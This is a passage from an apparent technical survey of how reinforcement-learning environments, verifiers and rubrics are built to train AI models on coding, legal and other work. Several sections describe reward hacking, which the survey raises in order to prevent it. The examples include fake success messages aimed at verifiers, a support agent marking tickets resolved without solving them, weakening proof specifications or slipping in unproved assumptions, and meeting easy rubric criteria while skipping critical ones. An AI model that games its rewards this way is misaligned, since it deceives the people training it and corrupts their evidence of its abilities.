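The result was 5,545 training tasks from 3,185 codebases in 23 programming languages. The median reference solution added or deleted 142 lines, and about two thirds of the solutions changed at least two source files.

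The researchers trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 on these tasks and tested it on five outside benchmarks. Its pass rate rose from 10.0% to 21.7% on DeepSWE and from 63.7% to 72.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on the command line. On ProgramBench, which asks models to rebuild whole programs, the share of programs that passed at least 95% of their tests rose from 4.5% to 21.5%. Scores also improved on SWE-bench Pro, which tests repository repairs, and on RepoZero, which involves translating C code into Rust. These gains show that the model learned more than how to restore deleted features.

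The researchers also varied the number of tasks. With 1,000, 3,000 and 5,545 filtered tasks, the DeepSWE score was 17.6%, 19.1% and 21.7%. About 8,000 tasks without the cleaning, the six-container check or the rollout filters gave only 17.1%, slightly less than 1,000 filtered tasks. Each increase in filtered tasks raised the score by only two or three of DeepSWE's 113 tasks, which is weak evidence on its own, but scores on 200 held-out CodeMidas tasks followed the same order. The experiment applied all the filters together, so it can't show how much of the gain came from choosing tasks of the right difficulty.

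### Building the solution before the task

Generated tasks are often only superficially difficult. A language model asked for a hard question may write a confusing one with an easy answer, or one with no clear answer. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026), a system from Amazon, is designed to avoid this by planning the solution first.

In one example, AutoGym receives a list of tools and a subject, in this case a manufacturer's suppliers. It chooses a fictional user and several difficulty settings. A language model then writes a blueprint with the steps of the solution: select this quarter's deliveries from metals suppliers in Asia, calculate the percentage that arrived on time, find the required percentage in the company's policies, and compare the two. After that, the model writes the question, in which the user vaguely asks whether the suppliers are "hitting the mark" without mentioning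 the required percentage or where to find it. AutoGym records everything the question leaves out and checks that a model can find it with the available tools.

The blueprint also includes distractors, such as a policy with a different percentage for a different measure, and a delivery log that shows only 50 rows at a time, although 96 are relevant. AutoGym then creates the database and runs the planned solution on it to get the correct answer. In the example, 78 of 96 deliveries (81.25%) were on time, below the required 90%. The verifier checks these results.

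This order is meant to guarantee that the question and the environment together contain enough information to reach the answer. It doesn't guarantee that a real person would ask the question or that a model would learn anything from it. It also works only if language models carry out the plan correctly, and they often didn't. In one experiment, AutoGym generated 350 office tasks with difficult settings, and only 280 remained after three rounds of repair. The share of tasks that were hard for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 57% to 39%. The number of easy tasks rose from about 105 to about 143 even though there were fewer tasks in total, so some tasks had looked harder only because they were broken. Human inspectors then checked every remaining task.

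Noronha and colleagues compared these tasks with 300 from human experts and 217 from an earlier generator, Agent World Model. All the tasks used the same tools. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6 over eight rollouts per task. Hard tasks have an average score below 0.30, and easy tasks have an average score of at least 0.80.

| Source of tasks | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
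| Human experts | 21.5% | 12.4% | 66.1% |
| Agent World Model | 4% | 6% | 90% |
| AutoGym, easier settings | 10% | 34.7% | 55.3% |
| AutoGym, harder settings | 39% | 10% | 51% |

The settings change the difficulty, and the harder ones produced more hard tasks than the experts did. But they produced fewer medium tasks, where rollouts are most likely to disagree. The easier settings may therefore be better for training this model, although some of the hard tasks probably have pass rates of 10 or 20% and are still useful.

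Each task cost $2–5 in model usage, not counting the inspectors' work. The only training test so far used an 8-billion-parameter model, whose score rose over 500 steps on 600 generated instruction-following tasks. This shows that the tasks were learnable, but not that the model got better at anything else.

### Hand-made against generated tasks

Mechanize, which sells hand-made tasks, has argued against relying on generated ones. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) claim that procedurally generated tasks are less diverse and give weaker reward signals. They reason that making more tasks on a fixed budget means spending less on each, which lowers quality and covers a narrower range of work. They predicted in August 2025 that AI laboratories would prefer quality to quantity within about a year, because running a task during training is expensive. They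 also expected laboratories to move from generated tasks toward full-time experts. The essay includes no experiment comparing generated and hand-made tasks.

Reflection's experience supports only part of this prediction. The company collected several million tasks from public repositories, vendors and its own generators, then kept nearly one million of the hardest and best, so it clearly preferred quality to quantity. But it found vendors' tasks good and difficult but expensive, and reports that its own pipelines met its needs for quality, difficulty and scale. Reflection is only one company, and it didn't publish a comparison of models trained on each source.

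The CodeMidas experiment also supports the preference for quality, since 3,000 filtered tasks gave better results than 8,000 unfiltered ones on all three benchmarks in that comparison. But both sets were generated, so the result weakens the assumption that generated tasks have to be low quality. Automatic filtering removed enough bad tasks to make a difference.

Better evidence supports the worry about narrowness. In *Hybrid-Gym* (2026), training on short, self-contained programs did little to improve a model's ability to repair whole repositories. Even training on writing documentation for repositories helped more. More complex training tasks also transferred better. Jiaxin Zhang's review cites two systems in which adding environments helped a lot at first and then much less. It also describes Endless Terminals, where models improved greatly on generated command-line tasks but much less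 on a benchmark made by people, unless they had first learned from examples of successful work. These findings suggest that the kind of task matters, but people can write narrow tasks too.

The strongest published result for hand-made tasks comes from Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, a company that sells them. They trained the open model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks written by experts, 1,000 on repositories and 700 on the command line. It improved on all six benchmarks they tried, including four released after the company had collected the training tasks. Two of the benchmarks also appear in the CodeMidas study:

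| Benchmark | 5,545 generated tasks (*CodeMidas*) | 1,700 expert tasks (Mehta and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 10.0% → 21.7% | 31.0% → 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.7% → 72.2% | 67.4% → 82.0% |

Training on fewer than a third as many expert tasks gave similar or larger gains, but this isn't a fair comparison. The two studies used different models and training algorithms, and only Mehta and colleagues gave partial credit. They also trained on command-line tasks in the style of Terminal-Bench, while the CodeMidas tasks only involved restoring missing features. They took their starting Terminal-Bench score from an outside evaluator instead of measuring it themselves.

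A real test would be to train copies of the same model separately on hand-made and generated tasks, with the same reward rule and the same amount of compute, then compare them on benchmarks that neither group of task writers had used. None of these studies did this. AutoGym compares its tasks with expert tasks only on difficulty, not on what a model learns from them.

### Choosing which ability to teach

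Mechanize's advice on finding ideas is more convincing than its case against generation. Mechanize tells engineers to look for a specific weakness in current models and build a task around it, because trying tasks at random is less efficient. The ideal task is difficult in several ways at once. For example, a model might have to question a simulated colleague repeatedly to find the cause of a subtle visual fault. New engineers often underestimate coding agents, so Mechanize suggests making the first idea ten times harder.

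CodeMidas would struggle to produce such a task, because a test writer would have no original program to run to see what a good conversation looks like. Its researchers chose the basic assignment, restoring a missing feature, and the agents found thousands of places to apply it. Barber and Denain's interviewees also thought that good task ideas depend on knowing the subject and having long experience with current models. One suggested that a heavy user of coding agents might know the agents' limits better than an AI researcher.

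Agents can help find a model's weaknesses and write tasks that target them. Noronha and colleagues had AutoGym analyse failed rollouts from the open model gpt-oss-120b. It identified problems with dates, time zones and schedules, then generated 100 tasks on this weakness, of which 92 passed the checks. Of these, 89% were easy for Claude Opus 4.6 and 59% were easy for gpt-oss-120b. The tasks did target a difference between the models, but more than half were still easy for gpt-oss-120b. Jiaxin Zhang describes a similar system, Agent-World, in which an agent looks for the model's weakest areas after each round of training and requests new tasks in them. The model continued to improve over several rounds.

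These systems can find weaknesses only in existing rollouts. If no task requires a model to consult a colleague, no failed rollout will show that it can't. Someone who uses the model for real work may notice the problem immediately. So although agents now do much of the work of producing tasks, varying them and filtering them by difficulty, people still have to recognise many of the abilities that existing tasks leave out.

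## Writing the verifier

A task can't be used for training until something can score the attempts. Coding agents write scoring code cheaply. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 generate complete simulated applications with tasks, and the verification code made up about 4% of the model costs. The hard part is deciding which attempts should pass. A model solving a task has to find only one correct solution, but the verifier has to accept every correct solution, including those its author never thought of, and reject everything else.

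### Kinds of verifier

| Kind | How it scores an attempt | What the author supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Compares the answer with a stored one | The only correct answer and the forms it may take |
| Tests | Run the model's code on chosen inputs | A working environment, inputs, and expected results that follow from the task |
| State check | Compares files or a database before and after the attempt | The changes that must happen and those that must not |
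| Judge model | Reads the attempt and gives a verdict | Criteria, and enough evidence to apply them |
| Code plus judge | A program collects facts about the result, and a judge model decides | The program and the criteria |
| Proof checker | Proves that a program meets a formal specification for all inputs | The specification |

Exact match suits a question with one short answer, such as the share of deliveries that arrived on time, though the author still has to decide whether "81%" is as good as "81.25%". A state check suits a task with many routes to the same result. A model booking a room may visit the pages in any order, because the program checks only the bookings. The author then has to anticipate side effects, such as a model that books the right room but also cancels someone else's. Judge models often need criteria written by experts.

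### How good agent-written verifiers are

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents write verifiers for 222 tasks from six public benchmarks. In 95 tasks the verifier checks which functions a model called and with what arguments, in 80 it checks what the model did in a simulated application, and in 47 it checks a repair to a code repository. The agent gets the same instruction and environment as a model solving the task, but no reference solution. It can write trial solutions to test its verifier, a program that returns pass or fail.

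The researchers then ran each program on hidden attempts, 4,993 in total. The 1,566 valid attempts consisted of one reference solution per task, plus variants that changed the formatting or reached the goal another way. The 3,427 invalid attempts included ordinary mistakes and 798 attacks on the verifier, such as fake success messages.

Six checks established whether the labels on these attempts were reliable. The researchers:

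1. ran each benchmark's own verifier on the attempts and compared its verdicts with the intended labels,
2. repeated the runs to find verdicts that changed,
3. confirmed that every recorded verdict belonged to the right attempt and version,
4. looked for identical attempts with opposite labels,
5. confirmed that the attempts would expose a verifier that accepted everything, rejected everything, or accepted only the reference solution,
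6. broke the benchmarks' verifiers on purpose in 1,410 ways, and confirmed that each change altered at least one verdict.

Of the original 267 tasks, 45 were removed because the benchmarks' own verifiers were faulty. In 35 tasks from Terminal-Bench, the program that read the test output counted skipped tests as passes.

The 19 models rejected 79.2–96.3% of invalid attempts but accepted only 21.1–70.2% of valid ones. The table shows six of the models. The score is the sum of the two rates minus 100, so a verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100.

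| Model | Valid attempts accepted | Invalid attempts rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.4% | 83.3% | 35.7 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

On average, the verifiers accepted 79.2% of valid attempts on function calls, 40.2% on code repairs and only 27.7% on tasks in simulated applications. The harness, the software that manages the model's turns and tools, also affected scores. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score, 66.2, in Anthropic's own Claude Code, while OpenAI's Codex lowered the score of every model tested in it. Telling GPT-6 Astra to reason harder changed its total score by little more than a point. The researchers generated only one set of verifiers per configuration, so small differences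 in rank mean little.

For the nine models with detailed records, 87.9–96.0% of false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every attempt at their task. In a separate batch of runs with GPT-6 Astra, 68 to 75 of the 222 verifiers rejected every attempt. The published rates imply that this model's other verifiers accepted more than 90% of valid attempts.

This is better news for builders than the headline rates suggest. A verifier that rejects everything also rejects the reference solution, so the usual before-and-after check catches it. Pipelines such as CodeMidas and MindForge can run this check because they start from working code, but the agents in VerifierBench could not. Agents probably write considerably better verifiers when a known solution exists. The 90% figure may still be too optimistic, because most of the valid variants differed from the reference solution only in presentation.

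### Verifiers that fit one solution

Suppose an agent has to write a verifier for the Python library bug described at the start. It reads the issue, reproduces the bug and decides that the repair belongs in `query.py`. It adds a rule limiting which files a patch may change, to stop models from tampering with the tests. Then it writes a trial repair in `query.py` and a patch that leaves the bug in place. The repair passes and the other patch fails, so the verifier appears to work.

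A model in training now fixes the bug in another file, `fields/__init__.py`. Nothing in the issue forbids this, but the rule rejects the patch before any test runs. Suppose 8 of 16 rollouts fix the bug, 4 in each file. The verifier accepts only the 4 in `query.py`, so the mean reward is 0.25. The 4 correct fixes in the other file get an advantage of −0.25, the same as the 8 failures, so the model learns to avoid a good solution.

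Yin and colleagues found almost exactly this in a task from the web framework Django. The agent's trial repair changed `query.py`, and none of its trials touched an `__init__.py` file. In a task from the plotting library Matplotlib, two verifiers prohibited changes to a folder containing the code for 3D axes, and each rejected all four valid repairs.

More trials of the same kind wouldn't help, because another repair in `query.py` would also pass, and a bad patch in a forbidden file would fail whether or not the file should be forbidden. Yin and colleagues recommend tracing each condition back to the task and testing solutions that vary whatever the task leaves open. They didn't test how well this works, but other verifiers for the Django task allowed the legitimate changes and still rejected the invalid patches.

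Some agents submitted a verifier without ever seeing it accept a valid solution. For a banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of permitted tools that left out a harmless query for looking up past disputes, and the verifier rejected all nine valid attempts. The agent had used up its 20 runs in the environment before it could finish testing the verifier, which it acknowledged in its final message. Reasoning harder made agents run out of runs more often. In one harness, the number of tasks where this happened rose from 4 to 77 of 127. The researchers chose the cases they examined to explain known failures, so the cases don't show how common each cause is.

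### Code, a judge model or both

Generated applications are often faulty, which makes strict verifier code risky, because a program that sees only the final database can't tell whether the model made a mistake or a tool crashed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 inspected 100 applications from Wang and colleagues' pipeline, Agent World Model, which also generated the easy tasks in the AutoGym comparison. It reported bugs in 83 of them, though these blocked only 11.5% of tasks.

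Their solution is to write code that compares the database before and after the attempt, then give its output and the full rollout to a judge model. The judge classifies the attempt as completed, partly completed, a model error or an environment fault. The researchers trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3 with the combined verifier, with the code alone and with the judge alone. The table shows the results, in per cent, on three outside benchmarks of tool use.

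| Benchmark | Model size | Untrained | Judge only | Code only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 4B | 54.9 | 51.9 | 55.7 | 64.5 |
| BFCLv3 | 8B | 53.8 | 55.5 | 60.0 | 65.9 |
| BFCLv3 | 14B | 61.3 | 65.4 | 65.0 | 70.2 |
| τ²-bench | 4B | 15.8 | 15.7 | 14.9 | 22.6 |
| τ²-bench | 8B | 26.4 | 26.4 | 29.6 | 33.5 |
| τ²-bench | 14B | 36.7 | 31.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 |
| MCP-Universe | 4B | 6.2 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
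| MCP-Universe | 8B | 6.7 | 10.6 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| MCP-Universe | 14B | 8.4 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 12.3 |

The verifier that combined code with a judge came first or tied for first in every comparison. With code alone or the judge alone, the largest model did worse on τ²-bench than before training. The judge alone beat code alone in six of the nine comparisons, although Wang and colleagues describe it as the weakest option. Code did better mainly on BFCLv3, which tests function calls.

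The comparison doesn't fully isolate the benefit of combining them, because the combined verifier could also give 0.1 for partly completed tasks, while the code gave only 0 or 1. The judge adds only about $1.80 to a training step of 1,024 rollouts, but it isn't perfectly consistent. When GPT-5.1 judged each of 100 rollouts five times, its verdict changed on 9.2% of them, compared with 23.7% for the open model Qwen3.5.

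### What a wrong score does to training

Let f be the false-acceptance rate, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong attempt. With rewards of 0 and 1, the expected reward of a wrong attempt is simply f. If r is the false-rejection rate, the expected reward of a correct attempt is 1 − r. When a share c of the rollouts is correct, the average advantages are

correct attempts: (1 − c)(1 − r − f)

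wrong attempts: −c(1 − r − f).

The factor 1 − r − f is a single task's VerifierBench score divided by 100. If it is positive, training favours correct attempts on average. If it is 0, the reward contains no information about correctness, and if it is negative, training favours mistakes.

These averages don't show what happens to individual rollouts. In the earlier group of 16 rollouts, each of the 4 correct ones has an advantage of 0.75 under a perfect verifier. If f = 0.25, the verifier also accepts 3 of the 12 wrong rollouts. The mean reward rises to 0.44, and all 7 accepted rollouts have an advantage of 0.56, so the update reinforces the 3 wrong ones as strongly as the 4 correct ones.

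A gap in a test suite lets the same mistake pass every time, so f is 1 for that mistake and training can't distinguish it from a correct solution. If the verifier's errors were random, a different mistake would pass each time and the effect would largely cancel out. The worst case is a group with no correct rollouts. If 3 of 16 pass because of the gap, each has an advantage of 0.81, more than a correct rollout had with the perfect verifier.

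Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how much damage such gaps do. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main analyses in writing before seeing the results. Copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO for 400 steps on 250 short Python exercises from MBPP, a public collection with about three tests per exercise. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 generated tests per exercise. One set of copies got its reward from the original tests and the other from the extra tests, with five random seeds each and everything else the same. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both sets on 292 exercises the models hadn't trained on.

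About 15% of the rollouts that the original tests rewarded failed the extra tests. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these failures and judged 48% to be wrong code (uncertainty range 36–61%). Many of the others came from flaws in the extra tests, which sometimes rejected correct code or used inputs that the exercise didn't allow. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one rewarded rollout, every rewarded rollout failed the extra tests, so the positive update reinforced only suspect code.

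The models nevertheless ended up almost equally good. Training with the stricter tests gave a lead of 0.20 percentage points on the new exercises (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74), and Zhang had decided beforehand to treat any difference below 1.5 points as unimportant. But the original tests inflated the score during training by 8.37 points, so a builder watching only the training reward would have overestimated the model.

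The faulty rewards seem to have done little harm because the model didn't learn to seek them out. Their share was about the same at the start and end of training, and untrained models already made most of the mistakes that the tests let through. The pattern held in two other model families, including runs of 800 steps, although the 800-step test in one family was too weak to detect moderate growth in the share of faulty rewards.

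This result offers little reassurance about training large models on long tasks, because Zhang tested only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on exercises that take a few lines of code and leave little room for shortcuts. The study could also have missed a real difference of up to 1.5 points. On new exercises with weak original tests, the stricter tests led by 1.6 points in one model family and trailed by 1.4 in another. Zhang also cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which deliberately introduced systematic errors made training stall or collapse, depending on their pattern rather than their overall rate.

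The study's most useful result for builders is a low-compute way to find weak tests before training. Zhang had the untrained model attempt each exercise 16 times and counted how many accepted solutions failed the extra tests. This count predicted where the faulty rewards would later appear, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Fixing the tests for 18 exercises would have removed about half of the suspect rewards. The method needs a second, stricter set of tests, which someone also has to check.

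### Judging code without running it

*Dockerless* (2026) verifies a patch without tests or the container they run in. Its verifier, built on a 9-billion-parameter model, receives the issue, a reference patch and the patch to be judged. It writes two to four questions, for example about which parts of the program the repair should affect. For each question, an agent searches the repository with read-only commands and returns an answer with evidence. The model then outputs 1 or 0, and the reward is the probability it assigns to 1.

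Inspecting the repository can help a verifier judge solutions that look different from the reference. In one Matplotlib task, a patch passed the tests but used a single conditional expression where the maintainers had introduced a new variable. An older verifier that didn't inspect the repository gave it 0.035 out of 1, while Dockerless gave it 0.996.

Dockerless is still much less reliable than this example suggests. Given one correct and one incorrect patch at random, it ranked the correct one higher 81% of the time on Python repairs and 72% on a benchmark covering other languages. The best general model used as a judge was 5 to 8 points worse. In training, however, it did nearly as well as running the tests:

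| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Dockerless as reward | Tests as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.6% | 62.0% | 62.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 47.7% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 35.3% | 35.2% | 35.7% |

These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because reinforcement learning added at most 3.6 points even with the tests. A model trained on a useless reward would have scored almost as high on SWE-bench Pro. A longer training run would be more informative.

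*Dockerless* also removes less work than its name implies. Its verifier needs a reference patch for every task and was trained on judgements that agreed with real test results. Some of those results came from SWE-Gym, where the audit described earlier found that many tests rejected reasonable repairs, so the model may have learned some of the same errors.

### Proof checkers as the reward

A proof checker verifies that a program meets its specification for every possible input, including inputs that tests miss. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used one to train models of up to 35 billion parameters. Each program has a fixed specification, and the model writes the code and the proof annotations, which are intermediate facts that help the checker complete the proof.

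A pass-or-fail reward works badly here, since early in training nearly every proof fails. But the checker also reports which obligations, the individual facts it has to prove, are still open. Ma and colleagues sort these into five categories, such as conditions that must hold when the program ends and conditions that must hold throughout a loop. If a task has N_c obligations in category c and e_c of them fail, the model earns

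r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c

for that category, and the partial score is the weighted average

Ω = Σ w_c r_c / Σ w_c.

A complete proof earns a bonus of 2. The researchers count the obligations before the attempt starts, so a model can't raise its score by setting itself easier ones.

A model could still cheat by weakening the specification or by telling the checker to assume what it should prove. A separate program therefore compares the model's specification with the original and looks for such assumptions. The model loses 1 point for changing the specification and 3 for unproved assumptions, and either one forfeits the bonus. An honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1, so it always scores higher than cheating.

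On a benchmark of programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, the share of new tasks that the 35-billion-parameter model solved and proved rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. Otherwise identical training with a pass-or-fail reward raised it to 71.0%. When the model only had to add annotations to finished code, the results were almost the same, at 76.7% and 75.2%. All these figures are somewhat optimistic because Ma and colleagues report the checkpoint that scored best on the test tasks.

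The difficulty moves to the specification. One of their examples is a program that searches a list for a value and returns its position, or the length of the list if the value is missing. The specification has three conditions:

- The result lies between 0 and the length of the list.
- If the result is less than the length, the value is at that position.
- The value doesn't appear anywhere before that position.

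If the author forgets the last condition, a program that always returns the length of the list, without reading its elements, can be proved correct. The proof checker can't detect the omission because it checks the program only against the conditions it receives.

Specifications for real software are much longer, with a median of 117 lines in SWE-Proof, which is based on real repository issues, compared with 16 in the Dafny benchmark. In one experiment on SWE-Proof, the model had to write a repository patch and a separate verified program that captures the required behaviour. After training, it fully proved 88.1% of the programs, but only 72.5% of the patches passed the project's hidden tests. A valid proof doesn't guarantee that the patch works, because the patch can differ from the verified program and the specification can omit something the tests check.

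## Expert judgement about what counts as good work

An expert can write a specification for a list-search program, but not for good legal advice. In much professional work, software records what a model produced but doesn't show whether it was good, so someone who knows the field has to say what a good answer contains and how much each part matters.

### Where the software falls short

*How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* by Auriel W describes a customer-support environment that rewards the model when a ticket changes from open to resolved. The model learns to click "resolve" without solving the customer's problem.

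In legal work the mistake is harder to see. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) describes a task in which a model checks whether a company's payments to its shareholders comply with US tax law. The untrained model assumed that the payments matched each person's share of the company and wrote a professional-looking memo that found the company largely compliant, but one shareholder had received too much in two separate years. A program that only checks whether the memo exists would pass it.

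Medicine and finance have the same problem. Medical advice can be accurate but omit a warning the patient needs, and a financial model can add up correctly but rest on an assumption no analyst would accept. Tests can show that code works, but not that other programmers will be able to maintain it. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions pass the unit tests, but some of them make better design trade-offs than others.

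### Turning judgement into a reward

A rubric breaks an expert's judgement into separate criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual formula for the reward:

R = Σ w_i s_i / W.

Here w_i is the weight of criterion i, s_i is 1 if a judge model finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not, and W is the sum of the positive weights. Criteria that describe mistakes to avoid have negative weights, and a result below 0 counts as 0.

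Suppose a doctor writes four criteria for grading a reply to a patient with chest pain. The reply should tell the patient to call an ambulance (weight 5), explain the likely causes (2), ask about medication (2) and be easy to read (1). A reply that meets everything except the first criterion scores 0.5. A reply that meets only the first also scores 0.5, so both earn the same reward in training, although the doctor would not consider them equally good. A model can raise its score by meeting the easy criteria and neglecting the critical one.

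One remedy is to group criteria and give credit only if the answer meets the whole group. The strictest version, which requires every criterion, is much harder to pass. In *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute*, the legal software company Harvey reports that its trained model met 91.3% of the criteria on the company's own benchmark but met all of them on only 12.6% of tasks. A model that met each criterion independently 91.3% of the time would meet all of them on about the same share of tasks if each task had 23 criteria.

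A weak model may learn little from such an all-or-nothing score. The number of criteria the expert includes also matters. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that models learned more from rubrics with a broad range of criteria than from rubrics with only the essential ones.

### Inside Mercor's legal environment

Mercor sells expert work to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the claim that environments need experts. But it has also published a benchmark, APEX-Agents, with all its files and rubrics. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes 480 tasks, 160 of them in corporate law. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, explains how environments are built in a Sequoia Capital talk, *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*.

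| Part | Lawyers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Project files | Write a scenario from a past project and outline the messages, emails and documents | Help write the documents |
| Task | Choose the question and work out the answer | Attempt the task, which shows the lawyer where they fail |
| Rubric | Write the criteria and a reference answer | Help the lawyer understand failed attempts |
| Scoring | Check a sample of the verdicts | Decide whether an answer meets each criterion |

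Lawyers wrote more of the benchmark than the table shows. According to Vidgen and colleagues, experts took roles such as partner and associate and worked on a fictional project for 5 to 10 days. They wrote emails, did research and produced finished documents, while one expert played the customer. The 12 legal projects average 161 files each. The model works on these files in copies of common office software.

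Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents* describes a task set after an incident involving a ship called the *Red Room*. The model must calculate the maximum liability of each of two companies under the US Oil Pollution Act, determine which is greater, and write a memo. The answer depends on a summary of the claims, the relevant law and a survey of the ship. The rubric's three criteria require the correct figure for each company, which for Star Tankers International is $56,709,300, and the conclusion that the two are equally liable.

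These criteria test whether the memo's figures are right, not how well it is written or argued, so a well-argued memo with an arithmetic error fails. The lawyer's judgement went into finding a question with a trap in it, working out the answer and deciding that only three points matter. The judge model has little left to interpret, which may be why its verdicts agreed with the experts' on 98.5% of the 747 decisions that Vidgen and colleagues checked.

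This expertise is expensive. Foody mentions a price of $2,000 per legal task, and he estimates that a task taking an expert ten hours at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500 before its margin.

Mercor's evidence that the tasks work comes from training models with a partner, Applied Compute. Foody, Vidgen and Robinson report that training on 874 expert tasks nearly doubled the scores of GLM 4.6, an open model, and tripled its pass rate in corporate law. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model based on GLM 4.7 reached 26.6% in corporate law after training on almost 2,000 tasks. Foody says the starting point was 4.7% and the computing cost about $500,000.

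None of the training tasks came from the benchmark, but the same company built both in a similar way. Mercor also did not train a second copy of the model on rubrics written by a model. The results therefore show that the model learned something from the expert tasks, but not that experts had to write them.

Agents also got better at these tasks quickly. In January 2026 the best agent completed 25.9% of the legal tasks. Mercor now lists GPT-6 Astra at 73.4%, though with different agent software. The experts had tested their ideas on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and kept making them harder. They would have to find harder problems to challenge the strongest current models.

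### How closely model-written rubrics match those of experts

Researchers compare rubrics by checking whether the criteria match, or by scoring the same answers with both rubrics and checking whether the scores agree. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) adds a third method, which is to edit an answer so that it meets or violates one rubric and see whether the score from the other rubric changes too. This is a stricter test, because careful answers tend to do well on both rubrics, and that alone can make the scores agree on unedited answers.

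Researchers often find that criteria written by models match experts' criteria poorly. *RubricRAG* (2026) tested how well the open model Qwen3-14B could write criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Without examples, the model captured some of the physicians' general intent but missed much of the clinical detail. Showing it examples of physicians' rubrics helped modestly. Choosing examples from similar questions brought its wording closer to the physicians' but didn't give the best match in meaning.

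In finance, *FinAutoRubric* (2026) found that existing rubric generators named most of the experts' criteria but left out the correct values. In the oil spill task, such a generator would write that the answer must state Star Tankers' maximum liability, without giving the amount, $56,709,300. The judge model would then have to solve the problem itself or accept any figure.

The system in *FinAutoRubric*, which uses expert guidance, supplied more of these values than any competitor. The researchers also scored eight answers to each question with generated and expert rubrics. The system's scores agreed best with the experts' on two of three benchmarks. Another generator did better on the third, but its lead could be due to chance. The expert rubrics for that benchmark listed many facts that the questions hadn't asked for, which caused part of the disagreement.

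Scores can agree fairly well even when the criteria differ. *RUBAS* (2026) compared rubrics from three models with a human-revised version on 200 agent safety tasks. The scoring patterns were broadly similar, but the human-revised version was generally stricter, which suggests that people mainly tightened vague or lenient criteria. GPT-5.1's scores differed from the human-revised version's by 0.115 on average and by 0.120 across its own repeated attempts. On this measure, human revision changed the scores about as much as asking the same model again, but in a consistent direction.

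A better method can narrow the gap without more experts. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) have a language model write several rubrics and keep the one that best separates good answers from bad ones. The system then adds criteria for requirements or mistakes the rubric missed and removes shallow or irrelevant ones, guided by the share of sample answers that meet each criterion. Across five benchmarks, its scores agreed with those from expert rubrics 9% better than the best competing generator's scores did. The researchers work at Handshake AI, which sells training data.

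Experts don't always agree with each other either. *ClinConsensus* (2026) had two groups of physicians, 90 in one and 45 in the other, independently judge whether answers met the same medical criteria. Agreement was substantial but varied with the model that wrote the answers. The agreement score fell below 0.6 out of 1 in 5–7% of cases for the three models with the highest agreement, and in more than 28% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. The physicians were only applying criteria, and they might have disagreed more about which criteria to write.

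### What happens when a model trains on them

Fewer experiments have tested how good the trained model becomes, which matters most to a builder. The clearest comparison is in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025). The researchers trained models on the same prompts, using rubrics written either by people or by OpenAI's o3-mini. The human rubrics gave better results, often by a significant margin. Training with them also beat training on a judge model's overall score without a rubric, by 0.8 to 10.9 points on nine measures.

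o3-mini is an old model by now, so this comparison may exaggerate the advantage that experts still have. The expert also doesn't have to write the rubric to be useful. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, models wrote better training rubrics for medical questions when they could see a reference answer. A doctor who writes one good answer may therefore supply much of what the rubric needs.

A 9-billion-parameter model trained with Rubricon's rubrics also scored 4.5% higher on HealthBench than one trained with rubrics from the best competing generator. This result does not show that Rubricon's rubrics are better for training than rubrics written by physicians.

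Close agreement with experts may not be the right target. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) trained a rubric generator in two stages, the second of which based its reward on pairs of better and worse answers. After that stage, the generator's criteria matched the experts' less closely, but it was almost as good at identifying the better answer.

Creative and general writing may need experts least. In *Writer-R1* (2026), a small model wrote criteria that other models used to revise their texts. With one of these models, the revisions scored as high as those based on human-curated criteria, and with two others they scored slightly higher (0.864 against 0.838 in the best case). The paper tested the criteria as advice rather than as a reward, so the revising models had no training in exploiting them. Judging prose also takes less expertise than calculating an oil company's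 liability, since most people can recognise good writing.

### What rubrics leave out

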